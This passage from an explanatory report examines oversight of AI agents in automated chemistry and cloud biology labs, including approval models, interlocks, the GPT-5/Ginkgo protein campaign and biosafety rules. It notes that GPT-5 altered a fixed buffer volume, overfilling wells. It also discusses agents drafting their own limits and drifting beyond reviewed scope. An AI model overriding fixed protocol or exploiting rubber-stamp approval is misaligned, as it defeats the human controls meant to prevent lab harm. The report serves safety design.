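P₀ is one atmosphere, the vapour pressure of ether at its boiling point T₀ (308 kelvin), and T is 363 kelvin, or 90 °C. ΔH is the energy needed to evaporate a mole of ether, about 26,500 joules, and R is the gas constant, 8.314. The vapour pressure at 90 °C is therefore about 4.8 atmospheres. A steel reactor built for pressure would hold this easily, but an ordinary glass flask could burst and release a cloud of very flammable vapour.

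In the Toronto system the request would fail because the agent has no command for heating anything. Leaving out a dangerous command is the simplest limit to build and to check. If the laboratory added a heater but kept the same approval process, the agent would include 90 °C in its draft limits, and the researcher would have to notice the problem before approving them. If the researcher missed it, the software would accept every request to heat the ether, because each one would match the approved limits. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their checks do not assess chemical hazards, and suggest adding a chemical-safety agent to review the limits before a person approves them.

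With *Safe-SDL*, the software would reserve the reactor and simulate the heating. The simulated pressure would exceed the flask's limit, so the software would reject the plan and prompt the agent for a new one. The agent might then propose 30 °C or a solvent with a higher boiling point.

| Check | What it would catch | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule: never heat a closed vessel above the solvent's boiling point | The request as written | Ether that the inventory lists as another solvent |
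| Simulation | Pressure above the vessel's limit | A cracked flask, or a reaction missing from the model |
| Hardware interlock that cuts the heater at a set pressure | A real rise in pressure, whatever the software predicted | Heat or gas from a reaction that continues without the heater |
| Human approver | A plan that makes no chemical sense, or a suspiciously old bottle of ether | A detail missing from the summary, such as the closed lid |

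The fixed rule would also block legitimate work in a steel reactor. A simulation could allow that work if somebody had entered the reactor's pressure rating correctly. The age of the bottle matters because ether slowly forms explosive peroxides in contact with air. Software could check the age too, but only if the inventory recorded when somebody opened the bottle.

Two reagents on the permitted list may still react in a way nobody foresaw, which is harder to guard against. If the reaction produces gas, a rule about ether won't prevent it, and a simulation that doesn't include the reaction will predict nothing unusual. An experienced chemist might or might not recognise the danger. A pressure-relief valve would still open, because it responds to pressure from any cause, though a very fast reaction could overwhelm it.

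Using very small amounts protects against reactions nobody predicted. Each reaction well in the Toronto experiment held two millionths of a mole of p-toluidine in 0.1 millilitres of solution. Even if the reaction released 500,000 joules per mole, a generous estimate, the well would produce one joule, enough to warm its 0.2 millilitres of liquid by about two degrees. A mistake by the agent that ruins a sample at this scale could start a fire in a litre of concentrated solution.

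Safety layers that rely on the same information can fail together, much as referees built on the same model share blind spots. *Safe-SDL* argues that its layers are independent, so that a single failure cannot cause harm, but this is too optimistic if they share information. If the inventory is wrong for one dangerous request in 100, every check that relies on it could miss that request. *Safe-SDL* gives an example of this kind of error. An automated synthesis produced an unwanted compound with the same molecular mass as the intended one, so the system treated the step as successful and carried on, ending up with a useless mixture. A pressure sensor on the vessel is valuable partly because it does not depend on the software's record of the contents.

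### What safety rules assume about people

The OSHA Laboratory Standard (Code of Federal Regulations, 2018), the main set of United States rules for laboratory chemicals, requires employers to have a written chemical hygiene plan setting out the procedures and protective equipment for the hazardous chemicals in a particular laboratory. The employer must appoint a chemical hygiene officer, list the operations that need prior approval, and train workers. The training must cover how to notice a leak, which can include the look or smell of a chemical.

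The standard does not require the officer or anyone else to be on site during an experiment. But it is written for laboratories with people in them, because its purpose is to protect employees. It exempts uses with no potential for employee exposure, such as ready-made pregnancy tests. Most laboratories would have a weak case for exempting a sealed room full of robots on the same grounds, because people still refill bottles, remove waste and repair equipment.

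The rule on prior approval would be useful for agents without any change in the law. A laboratory's plan could require a person's approval before an agent heats a closed vessel or combines two reagents for the first time.

The European Union's Chemical Agents Directive of 1998 requires risk assessment and training, and it allows a new activity with hazardous chemicals to begin only after somebody has assessed the risk and put the necessary precautions in place. This rule is hard to apply to an agent that chooses new mixtures overnight. If each new mixture counts as a new activity, the agent has to wait for an assessment every time. One assessment could instead cover the whole campaign, but the assessor would then have to consider in advance every mixture the agent might choose.

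### Nobody in the room

Safety officials had already considered experiments that run unattended. OSHA's *Occupational Exposure to Hazardous Chemicals in Laboratories (Non-Mandatory Appendix); Technical Amendment* (2013) advises laboratories to leave the lights on, post signs about the experiment and its hazardous substances, and display an emergency contact. It also advises having other workers check on the experiment periodically, if possible. These recommendations are not legally binding.

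Door signs work well for an experiment that somebody sets up in the evening and collects in the morning. An agent may change the experiment several times overnight, so a sign posted at 6 p.m. could be wrong by midnight. A screen by the door showing the current contents of each vessel would be more useful to a firefighter, provided the run log is accurate and the screen still has power.

Sisson reports that the A-Lab's robots cannot always reset themselves after a halt, so at night they depend on a graduate student who logs in from bed. This works for a jam, but less well for a reaction that is heating itself. If the temperature is rising by 5 °C per minute and the student takes 15 minutes to wake up and log in, the reaction will be 75 °C hotter by then. Some materials laboratories heat samples to over 3,000 kelvin within milliseconds, which is far too fast for anyone to intervene, so the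 equipment needs automatic safeguards.

Stopping equipment is not always safe. A robot arm that stops moving is usually harmless, but stopping a stirrer or a cooling pump can make a reaction hotter. For each piece of equipment, engineers have to decide which parts should stop in an emergency and which should keep running.

If remote repairs fail, the student may be tempted to go to the laboratory alone at night. OSHA advises strictly against working alone, and the student would be entering a room where something had already gone wrong. Unless the fault is dangerous to leave, it would be better left until morning. If leaving it is dangerous, at least two trained people or the fire service should go.

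### Approving every step or the whole campaign

A person who approves every step can stop a plan that an earlier result has made dangerous, but waiting for approval delays the work. The Toronto agent would have had to wait at its first request during the 8 hours and 27 minutes when no researcher sent a message. In the experiment with food colouring, somebody would have had to approve a new mixture every five minutes for four hours.

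People who approve hundreds of harmless requests may also stop reading them. *Safe-SDL* warns that human oversight could become a rubber stamp, but offers no data on how often this happens. The experiment by Herdağdelen and colleagues gives some indirect evidence. Specialists usually followed an agent's suggestions, so an agent's proposals seem to influence the people who are supposed to judge them. But those suggestions were all defensible, so the experiment does not show that people would approve something dangerous.

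Campaign approval lets a person examine the whole plan in one sitting and then lets the agent work through the night. But the person has to foresee what the agent might do within the limits. In the Toronto system, the agent also drafts the limits, so a tired researcher might accept a draft that omits something important. A laboratory can guard against this with a few limits that no campaign approval can change, such as a maximum temperature set in the heater's own controller.

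A mixture of the two is probably better than either alone. *PUDA* (2026), a control system for self-driving laboratories, lets an agent combine commands that people have reviewed but doesn't let it rewrite the code that controls the equipment. It can also make the agent wait for approval before it moves an instrument, applies a voltage, heats a reactor or uses up a sample. Requiring approval for all four would be close to requiring it for every step, because most experiments involve moving an instrument or using up a sample. It would make more sense to require individual approval only for steps that could injure someone.

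Suppose a campaign has 200 steps, ten of which involve heat or pressure. An approver who checks every step for five seconds needs about 17 minutes. If the approver instead approves the other 190 steps as part of the campaign, the same 17 minutes allows 100 seconds for each of the ten risky steps. The agent could also do the harmless measurements at night and save the risky steps for the morning, when the approver is awake and somebody is there to respond if the approval was a mistake.

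## Biology experiments designed by AI and run in remote laboratories

The Toronto agent worked within limits that one research group had set for its own instrument. An agent can also send its experiments to a remote laboratory run by another organisation. These laboratories, often called cloud laboratories, take instructions over the internet, run them on robots and send back the data. The customer may never see the equipment, and the operator may not know what the experiment is for, so each may assume that the other has checked the experiment for danger.

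In the best-known biology example, OpenAI's model GPT-5 designed experiments that robots ran at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks in Boston. Because the materials were harmless, the project is a good case for studying both what people and software checked and what they did not need to check.

### Six rounds of protein recipes

Cells make proteins by following instructions in DNA. In cell-free protein synthesis, scientists break bacteria open and use the contents, called lysate, to make a protein without living cells. They add DNA that encodes the protein, along with salts, amino acids and a source of energy. The ingredients affect one another, so a good recipe is hard to find by intuition.

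Smith, Wong and colleagues describe in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* how GPT-5 looked for a cheaper recipe for a green fluorescent protein. GPT-5 designed experiments for plastic plates with 384 wells, each plate holding four copies of 78 mixtures plus controls. Robots filled and incubated the plates, then measured the glow, which shows how much protein each mixture made. GPT-5 analysed the results, wrote a notebook entry and designed the next round of experiments.

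| Round | Plates | Mixtures | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | 7,502 | GPT-5 started without any data |
| 2 | 32 | 1,656 | Results of round 1 |
| 3 | 64 | 3,586 | Extra ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested |
| 4 | 48 | 3,211 | Internet, computer, a rival's paper, better DNA and lysate |
| 5 | 62 | 4,244 | Results of round 4 |
| 6 | 128 | 7,809 | Designs ranked by a scoring guide that experts wrote |

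These mixtures add up to 28,008, although Smith and colleagues give a total of 29,527 for the same 480 plates. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports more than 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates for the six rounds. Smith and colleagues also report those larger totals, but don't assign the extra 100 plates to any round.

Smith and colleagues say that people mostly prepared, loaded and unloaded materials. But people also chose the problem, wrote every protocol that the robots followed, bought the ingredients GPT-5 asked for, and improved the DNA and the lysate. Six people monitored the laboratory remotely. When GPT-5 noted that copies of the same mixture gave very different yields, staff reformulated several stock solutions, and the typical variation on a plate fell to 17%.

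### Where the 40% saving came from

The best recipe made the protein for $422 per gram, 40% less than the $698 for a recipe that Michael Jewett's laboratory at Stanford University had published in August 2025. The yield was 27% higher, at 3.04 grams per litre instead of 2.39.

The cost per gram is the cost of a litre of mixture divided by the grams of protein it produces. Jewett's mixture cost $1,676 per litre, and the new one costs about $1,283, or $393 less. Only about $65 of the saving came from the salts, sugars and other ingredients that GPT-5 varied. The other $328 came from using less lysate and DNA, the amounts of which the standard protocol kept the same in every mixture. If lysate and DNA had cost as much per litre as in Jewett's recipe, protein would have cost about $530 per gram at the new yield, a saving of 24%. This split is rough, and it may understate GPT-5's contribution,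 because getting more protein from less lysate is itself an achievement.

Some of the higher yield may also have come from better lysate. Performance jumped in round 4, just after the team improved its lysate and DNA and gave GPT-5 access to the internet, a computer and Jewett's paper. Smith and colleagues compared their results with Jewett's published figures. Making his recipe with Ginkgo's improved lysate would have shown how much of the gain came from the new mixture.

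The $422 figure also comes from tubes that people filled by hand. Tubes let in more oxygen than the robots' small wells, where the same recipe yielded only 0.29 grams per litre, compared with roughly 0.25 for Jewett's recipe. Luck is a less serious concern, even though the team chose from tens of thousands of mixtures, because the team retested the leading recipes and all six in the final table cost between $422 and $470.

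Before GPT-5 had seen Jewett's paper, it proposed replacing an expensive group of ingredients with cheaper precursors, a change central to Jewett's recipe. Buntz (2026), in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*, considers this some of the strongest evidence that the model did more than a sophisticated search. Jewett called the final recipe "broadly similar" to his and said it was hard to know how much his published work had helped.

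### What the software checked

Before a plate went to the robots, a program checked GPT-5's design against a template, covering the layout, the controls, the number of copies, whether each ingredient was available and whether the volumes were allowed. According to OpenAI, this kept out "paper experiments", which look plausible but which robots can't carry out. Some designs failed the check, so the team generated twice as many as it needed.

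The laboratory ran two flawed plates. In one, GPT-5 had changed the fixed volume of a buffer to make room for more ingredients, which overfilled the wells. In the other, a unit conversion error meant that, of the ingredients GPT-5 listed, only two sugars were in each well, and no protein formed. Smith and colleagues say they discovered both flaws afterwards and then added a rule to the template to prevent overfilling. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* probably describes the same overfilled plate. It reports that GPT-5 entered a negative amount of water and that technicians noticed but ran the plate anyway.

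In the first three rounds, a second language model also graded the designs in the role of a senior scientist. Both high-graded and low-graded designs produced good recipes, and costs kept falling in the two rounds without grading. The team could not establish that the grades helped.

None of these checks screened for biological danger. The most important safeguard was part of the set-up, in which people supplied the DNA and GPT-5 could not change it. DNA determines which protein a mixture makes, so GPT-5 could affect what the green protein cost to make and whether it was made at all, but it could not make a different protein. If an agent could also choose the DNA, the same template would accept a harmful gene as long as the volumes were right.

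### Outside tests and newer campaigns

No outside laboratory appears to have published a replication of the result. All the paper's authors work or used to work for the two companies, which also funded the study. The recipe is on sale, so a competent laboratory could test it without much trouble. The recipe may not suit other proteins. Smith and colleagues tried one of their leading recipes on twelve others and detected nine, but only six reached a level visible in a standard laboratory test.

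Jewett raised a different objection, according to 张雅琦 in *AI杀入科学家“主场”！OpenAI智能体将挑战人类蛋白质设计*. Robots had run about 30,000 experiments for OpenAI, while his students had done 1,231 by hand, so nobody could tell whether GPT-5 designed better experiments or just had more of them. Ginkgo therefore planned a contest in which human teams and OpenAI's agents would all use its robots, starting with the same green protein. The contest was due to run from mid-October to the end of 2026. Each team may add up to ten chemicals that are not on Ginkgo's list, which leaves room for expert judgment but requires somebody to consider whether each addition is safe.

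Google tested its Co-Scientist agent on several kinds of laboratory work in August, according to the Chinese technology site 机器之心. In the biology test, the agent received photographs of colonies of engineered bacteria at some doses of a chemical and predicted how they would look at doses in between. On three of four measures, the predictions did not differ significantly from the real colonies, though that does not prove they matched. On the fourth, the predicted colonies were too round.

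A materials experiment from the same project shows why a remote customer who sees only the data might blame a recipe for an equipment fault. A recipe that the agent had helped to develop succeeded in only 11.5% of attempts before researchers found that oxygen was leaking into the furnace. After they cleaned the tube, replaced the seals and improved maintenance, the rate rose to 68%.

Fang, Zitnik and colleagues wrote in August that evidence for the full loop from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis in biomedicine was "still often anecdotal". Access to laboratory equipment is growing faster than that evidence. Ginkgo opened its remote laboratory to researchers everywhere on 2 March 2026, with prices from $39 per run. Chowdhry reports in *Ginkgo Bioworks To Build Autonomous Lab At Novo’s New U.S. R&D Site* that the company will also build an automated laboratory for the drug maker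 Novo that can connect to agents able to write protocols, a task reserved for people at Ginkgo in 2025.

### Who reviews a biology experiment

Four parties may look at a biology experiment before it starts:

- The investigator, the scientist in charge, assesses the risks and is responsible for the work.
- An institutional biosafety committee, made up of scientists, safety staff and people from outside the institution, reviews experiments with engineered DNA and, at many institutions, other biological hazards.
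- The funder decides whether to pay, and can attach conditions or refuse.
- The company that makes the DNA can compare the order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. This is called DNA synthesis screening.

The investigator and the committee also decide which of four biosafety levels the work needs. Each level is a set of precautions matched to the danger.

| Level | Typical agents | Example |
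|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not known to make healthy adults ill | Ordinary laboratory strains of *E. coli* |
| 2 | Cause disease, but with moderate risk to staff and the public | *Salmonella* |
| 3 | Can cause serious or fatal disease when inhaled | The tuberculosis bacterium |
| 4 | Often fatal, usually with no vaccine or treatment | Ebola virus |

Biosafety levels protect people from accidents. They do little to address the risks of dual-use research, which has a legitimate purpose but produces knowledge, materials or methods that someone could also use to cause harm. For example, a computer analysis of a virus needs no biosafety level, but someone might misuse its results. Reviewers therefore have to consider possible misuse as well as accidents.

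### One harmless experiment from proposal to robot

Suppose a small food company wants to make lactase, the enzyme used to make milk lactose-free, more cheaply. Its AI agent proposes a slightly altered gene, orders the DNA, writes a recipe for cell-free production of the enzyme, and books time at a remote laboratory.

| Stage | Who could review it | When the review may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| The agent proposes the experiment | Investigator | The company has no biologist, or the biologist reads only a summary |
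| The company pays for it | Funder | The money is the company's own |
| The company approves it | Biosafety committee | No rule or contract requires a committee |
| The agent orders the gene | DNA company | The seller doesn't screen, or the laboratory makes its own DNA |
| The agent books the robots | Remote laboratory | The software checks only whether the robots can do the work |

The lactase experiment could skip all of these reviews without hurting anyone, but an experiment that needs review could take the same route. If each of four reviewers independently missed a given danger 20% of the time, all four would miss it 0.16% of the time (0.2⁴). Without the funder and the committee, the remaining two would both miss it 4% of the time (0.2²), which is 25 times as often. The real figures would probably be higher, because most of these reviewers rely on the same description of the experiment,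 which the agent may have written.

One organisation can also fill several of these roles. In the GPT-5 campaign, Ginkgo assembled the DNA, prepared the lysate and ran the robots. This did not matter for a green protein that laboratories everywhere use, but for riskier work, the same company would be doing both the DNA seller's check and the laboratory's check. Outsiders have a similar problem with Anthropic's own biology laboratory, because they know its biosafety levels only from the company.

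### The rules in late 2026

In the United States, whether most of these reviews are required depends on who funds the research. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, set up the system of biosafety committees nearly 50 years ago through the NIH Guidelines. The guidelines cover research with engineered or synthetic DNA at any institution that receives NIH money for such research, including that institution's privately funded projects. A company that receives no federal money can follow them voluntarily. The guidelines generally exempt DNA that is not inside a cell, organism or virus, so a committee would seldom have to approve the lactase reaction, though growing bacteria that carry the gene might need its review.

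NIH plans to replace the guidelines. Its *Request for Comment* (2026) sets out a draft policy that would cover all biohazards, strengthen the committees and reduce paperwork for low-risk research. The comment period ended on 19 October, and the existing guidelines apply until NIH finalises the new policy.

A separate policy covers the most dangerous work. In May 2025, an executive order told federal funders to pause or review gain-of-function research that they considered dangerous. Gain-of-function experiments give a pathogen new properties, such as the ability to spread more easily. The permanent policy followed on 28 July 2026. *NIH Announces Policy to Prohibit Gain-of-Function Research* (Salgado, 2026) quotes NIH director Jay Bhattacharya calling it the federal government's first "explicit prohibition".

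According to the Chinese magazine 科技导报, the policy covers all pathogens, whereas earlier rules focused on certain ones, and it bars federal funding for seven kinds of research. Scientists and universities must identify potentially dangerous work and weigh its risks and benefits before they apply for a grant. An independent board then reviews such projects, which the funding agencies used to do. Violators can lose their funding and be barred from new federal life-science grants for up to five years. Agencies had 120 days, until late November, to publish detailed instructions.

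SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of stricter rules fear the wording is too vague to clarify what the government will fund. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for tighter oversight, thinks the policy could be too lenient or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University believes it is meant to discourage all research on infectious disease. Scientists may worry because an earlier pause stopped 40 projects, about half of them related to tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

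DNA screening policy, like the committees, covers only federally funded research. The 2025 order also called for a new screening policy, and NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* calls the resulting system workable for federally funded science but leaves it to Congress to cover everyone else. The administration also wants Congress to pass a law on privately funded pathogen research.

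Oversight in the United Kingdom and the European Union depends less on who funds the work. Their rules on the contained use of genetically modified micro-organisms require a risk assessment regardless of funding, and the laboratory must notify the authorities of its premises and of riskier work. A cell-free reaction contains no living organism, so it may fall outside those rules, though workplace safety law still applies. The UK government's 2024 guidance on screening DNA orders was voluntary. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed making checks compulsory for sellers of certain biotechnology products.

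These rules mostly apply to an organism, a facility, a funder or an activity, so an experiment doesn't get extra review just because software proposed it. The people in charge are responsible for an experiment designed by an AI agent just as they are for one they designed themselves. This is sensible for a single experiment, since one with lactase is equally harmless whether a person or an AI proposed it.

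Advance review works less well for a campaign that changes direction. Under the American policy, the risk assessment comes before the grant application, when a scientist can describe a plan but not the thousands of experiments an agent may later choose. The agent could move on to experiments the reviewers hadn't considered without any person deciding that it should. A committee or funder could prevent this by approving a fixed list of organisms, genes and types of experiment, and requiring a new review before the agent uses anything else.

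An AI agent looking for the cheapest remote laboratory might choose one abroad. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that federal policy takes a stricter approach to work with other countries, including reviewing the safety standards of foreign institutions. A federally funded scientist would therefore need to restrict the agent's choice of laboratory beforehand.

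### Checks that remote laboratories could add

Biosecurity specialists have proposed that remote laboratories adopt some of the DNA industry's precautions. The simplest is to confirm, before opening an account, who the customer is, what institution or company they belong to, and who is responsible for any agent using the account. The laboratory would do this once per customer, so it adds little to the cost of each run. The check would be hardest on students, independent scientists and new companies, who may have a good reason for an experiment but no institution to vouch for them. The laboratory could still give them access to a short list of harmless materials.

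Screening protocols costs more when people do it. A reviewer who earns $60 an hour and spends ten minutes on a $39 run adds $10, or about a quarter of the price. Reviewing the 480 plates that GPT-5 designed would have taken 80 hours at that rate, mostly spent checking small differences in the amount of salt. Reviewing the DNA, the lysate and the list of ingredients once would have been much quicker and more useful, because those determined what could go wrong. The laboratory would then need another human review only when one of them changed.

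Software could do the first round of screening, but the number of false alarms would depend on whether it screened separate mixtures or plates. If it wrongly flagged 1% of cases, it would flag about 360 of 36,000 mixtures or about six of 580 plates. The laboratory also shouldn't rely on the customer's agent to judge its own protocols. *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* describes OpenAI's 100-task benchmark of 6 November, which tests how well agents interpret raw experimental data. An agent could do this very well and still fail to recognise an experiment that shouldn't be run.

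Privacy is a stronger objection than cost for many companies. A protocol can reveal a drug candidate before the company has applied for a patent, and customers won't want a remote laboratory to pass it to competitors or a central database. The laboratory could screen protocols on its own computers and keep only the screening result, unless something looked dangerous. But then each laboratory would see only the work sent to it. To notice a worrying pattern across laboratories, operators would have to share at least some information about customers. An honest customer who triggered a false alarm could then find it hard to get work done anywhere.

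Laboratories can share incident reports while revealing much less private information. Another laboratory could learn from Ginkgo's overfilled plate, for example, to reject impossible volumes without knowing the recipe or the customer. Operators may fear bad publicity or lawsuits if they report more serious mistakes, so a confidential system run by an outside body would probably collect more reports than a public list. Regulators would still need to hear directly about injuries and releases.

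Waiting for approval slows research by AI agents more than research by people. GPT-5 could analyse its data and propose new experiments in about an hour, while many biosafety committees meet once a month. If a committee had to approve every new batch, the robots would be idle most of the time, and customers would have a reason to look for a laboratory with less strict review. Approving a whole campaign in advance, as the Toronto researcher did, would avoid most of that delay.
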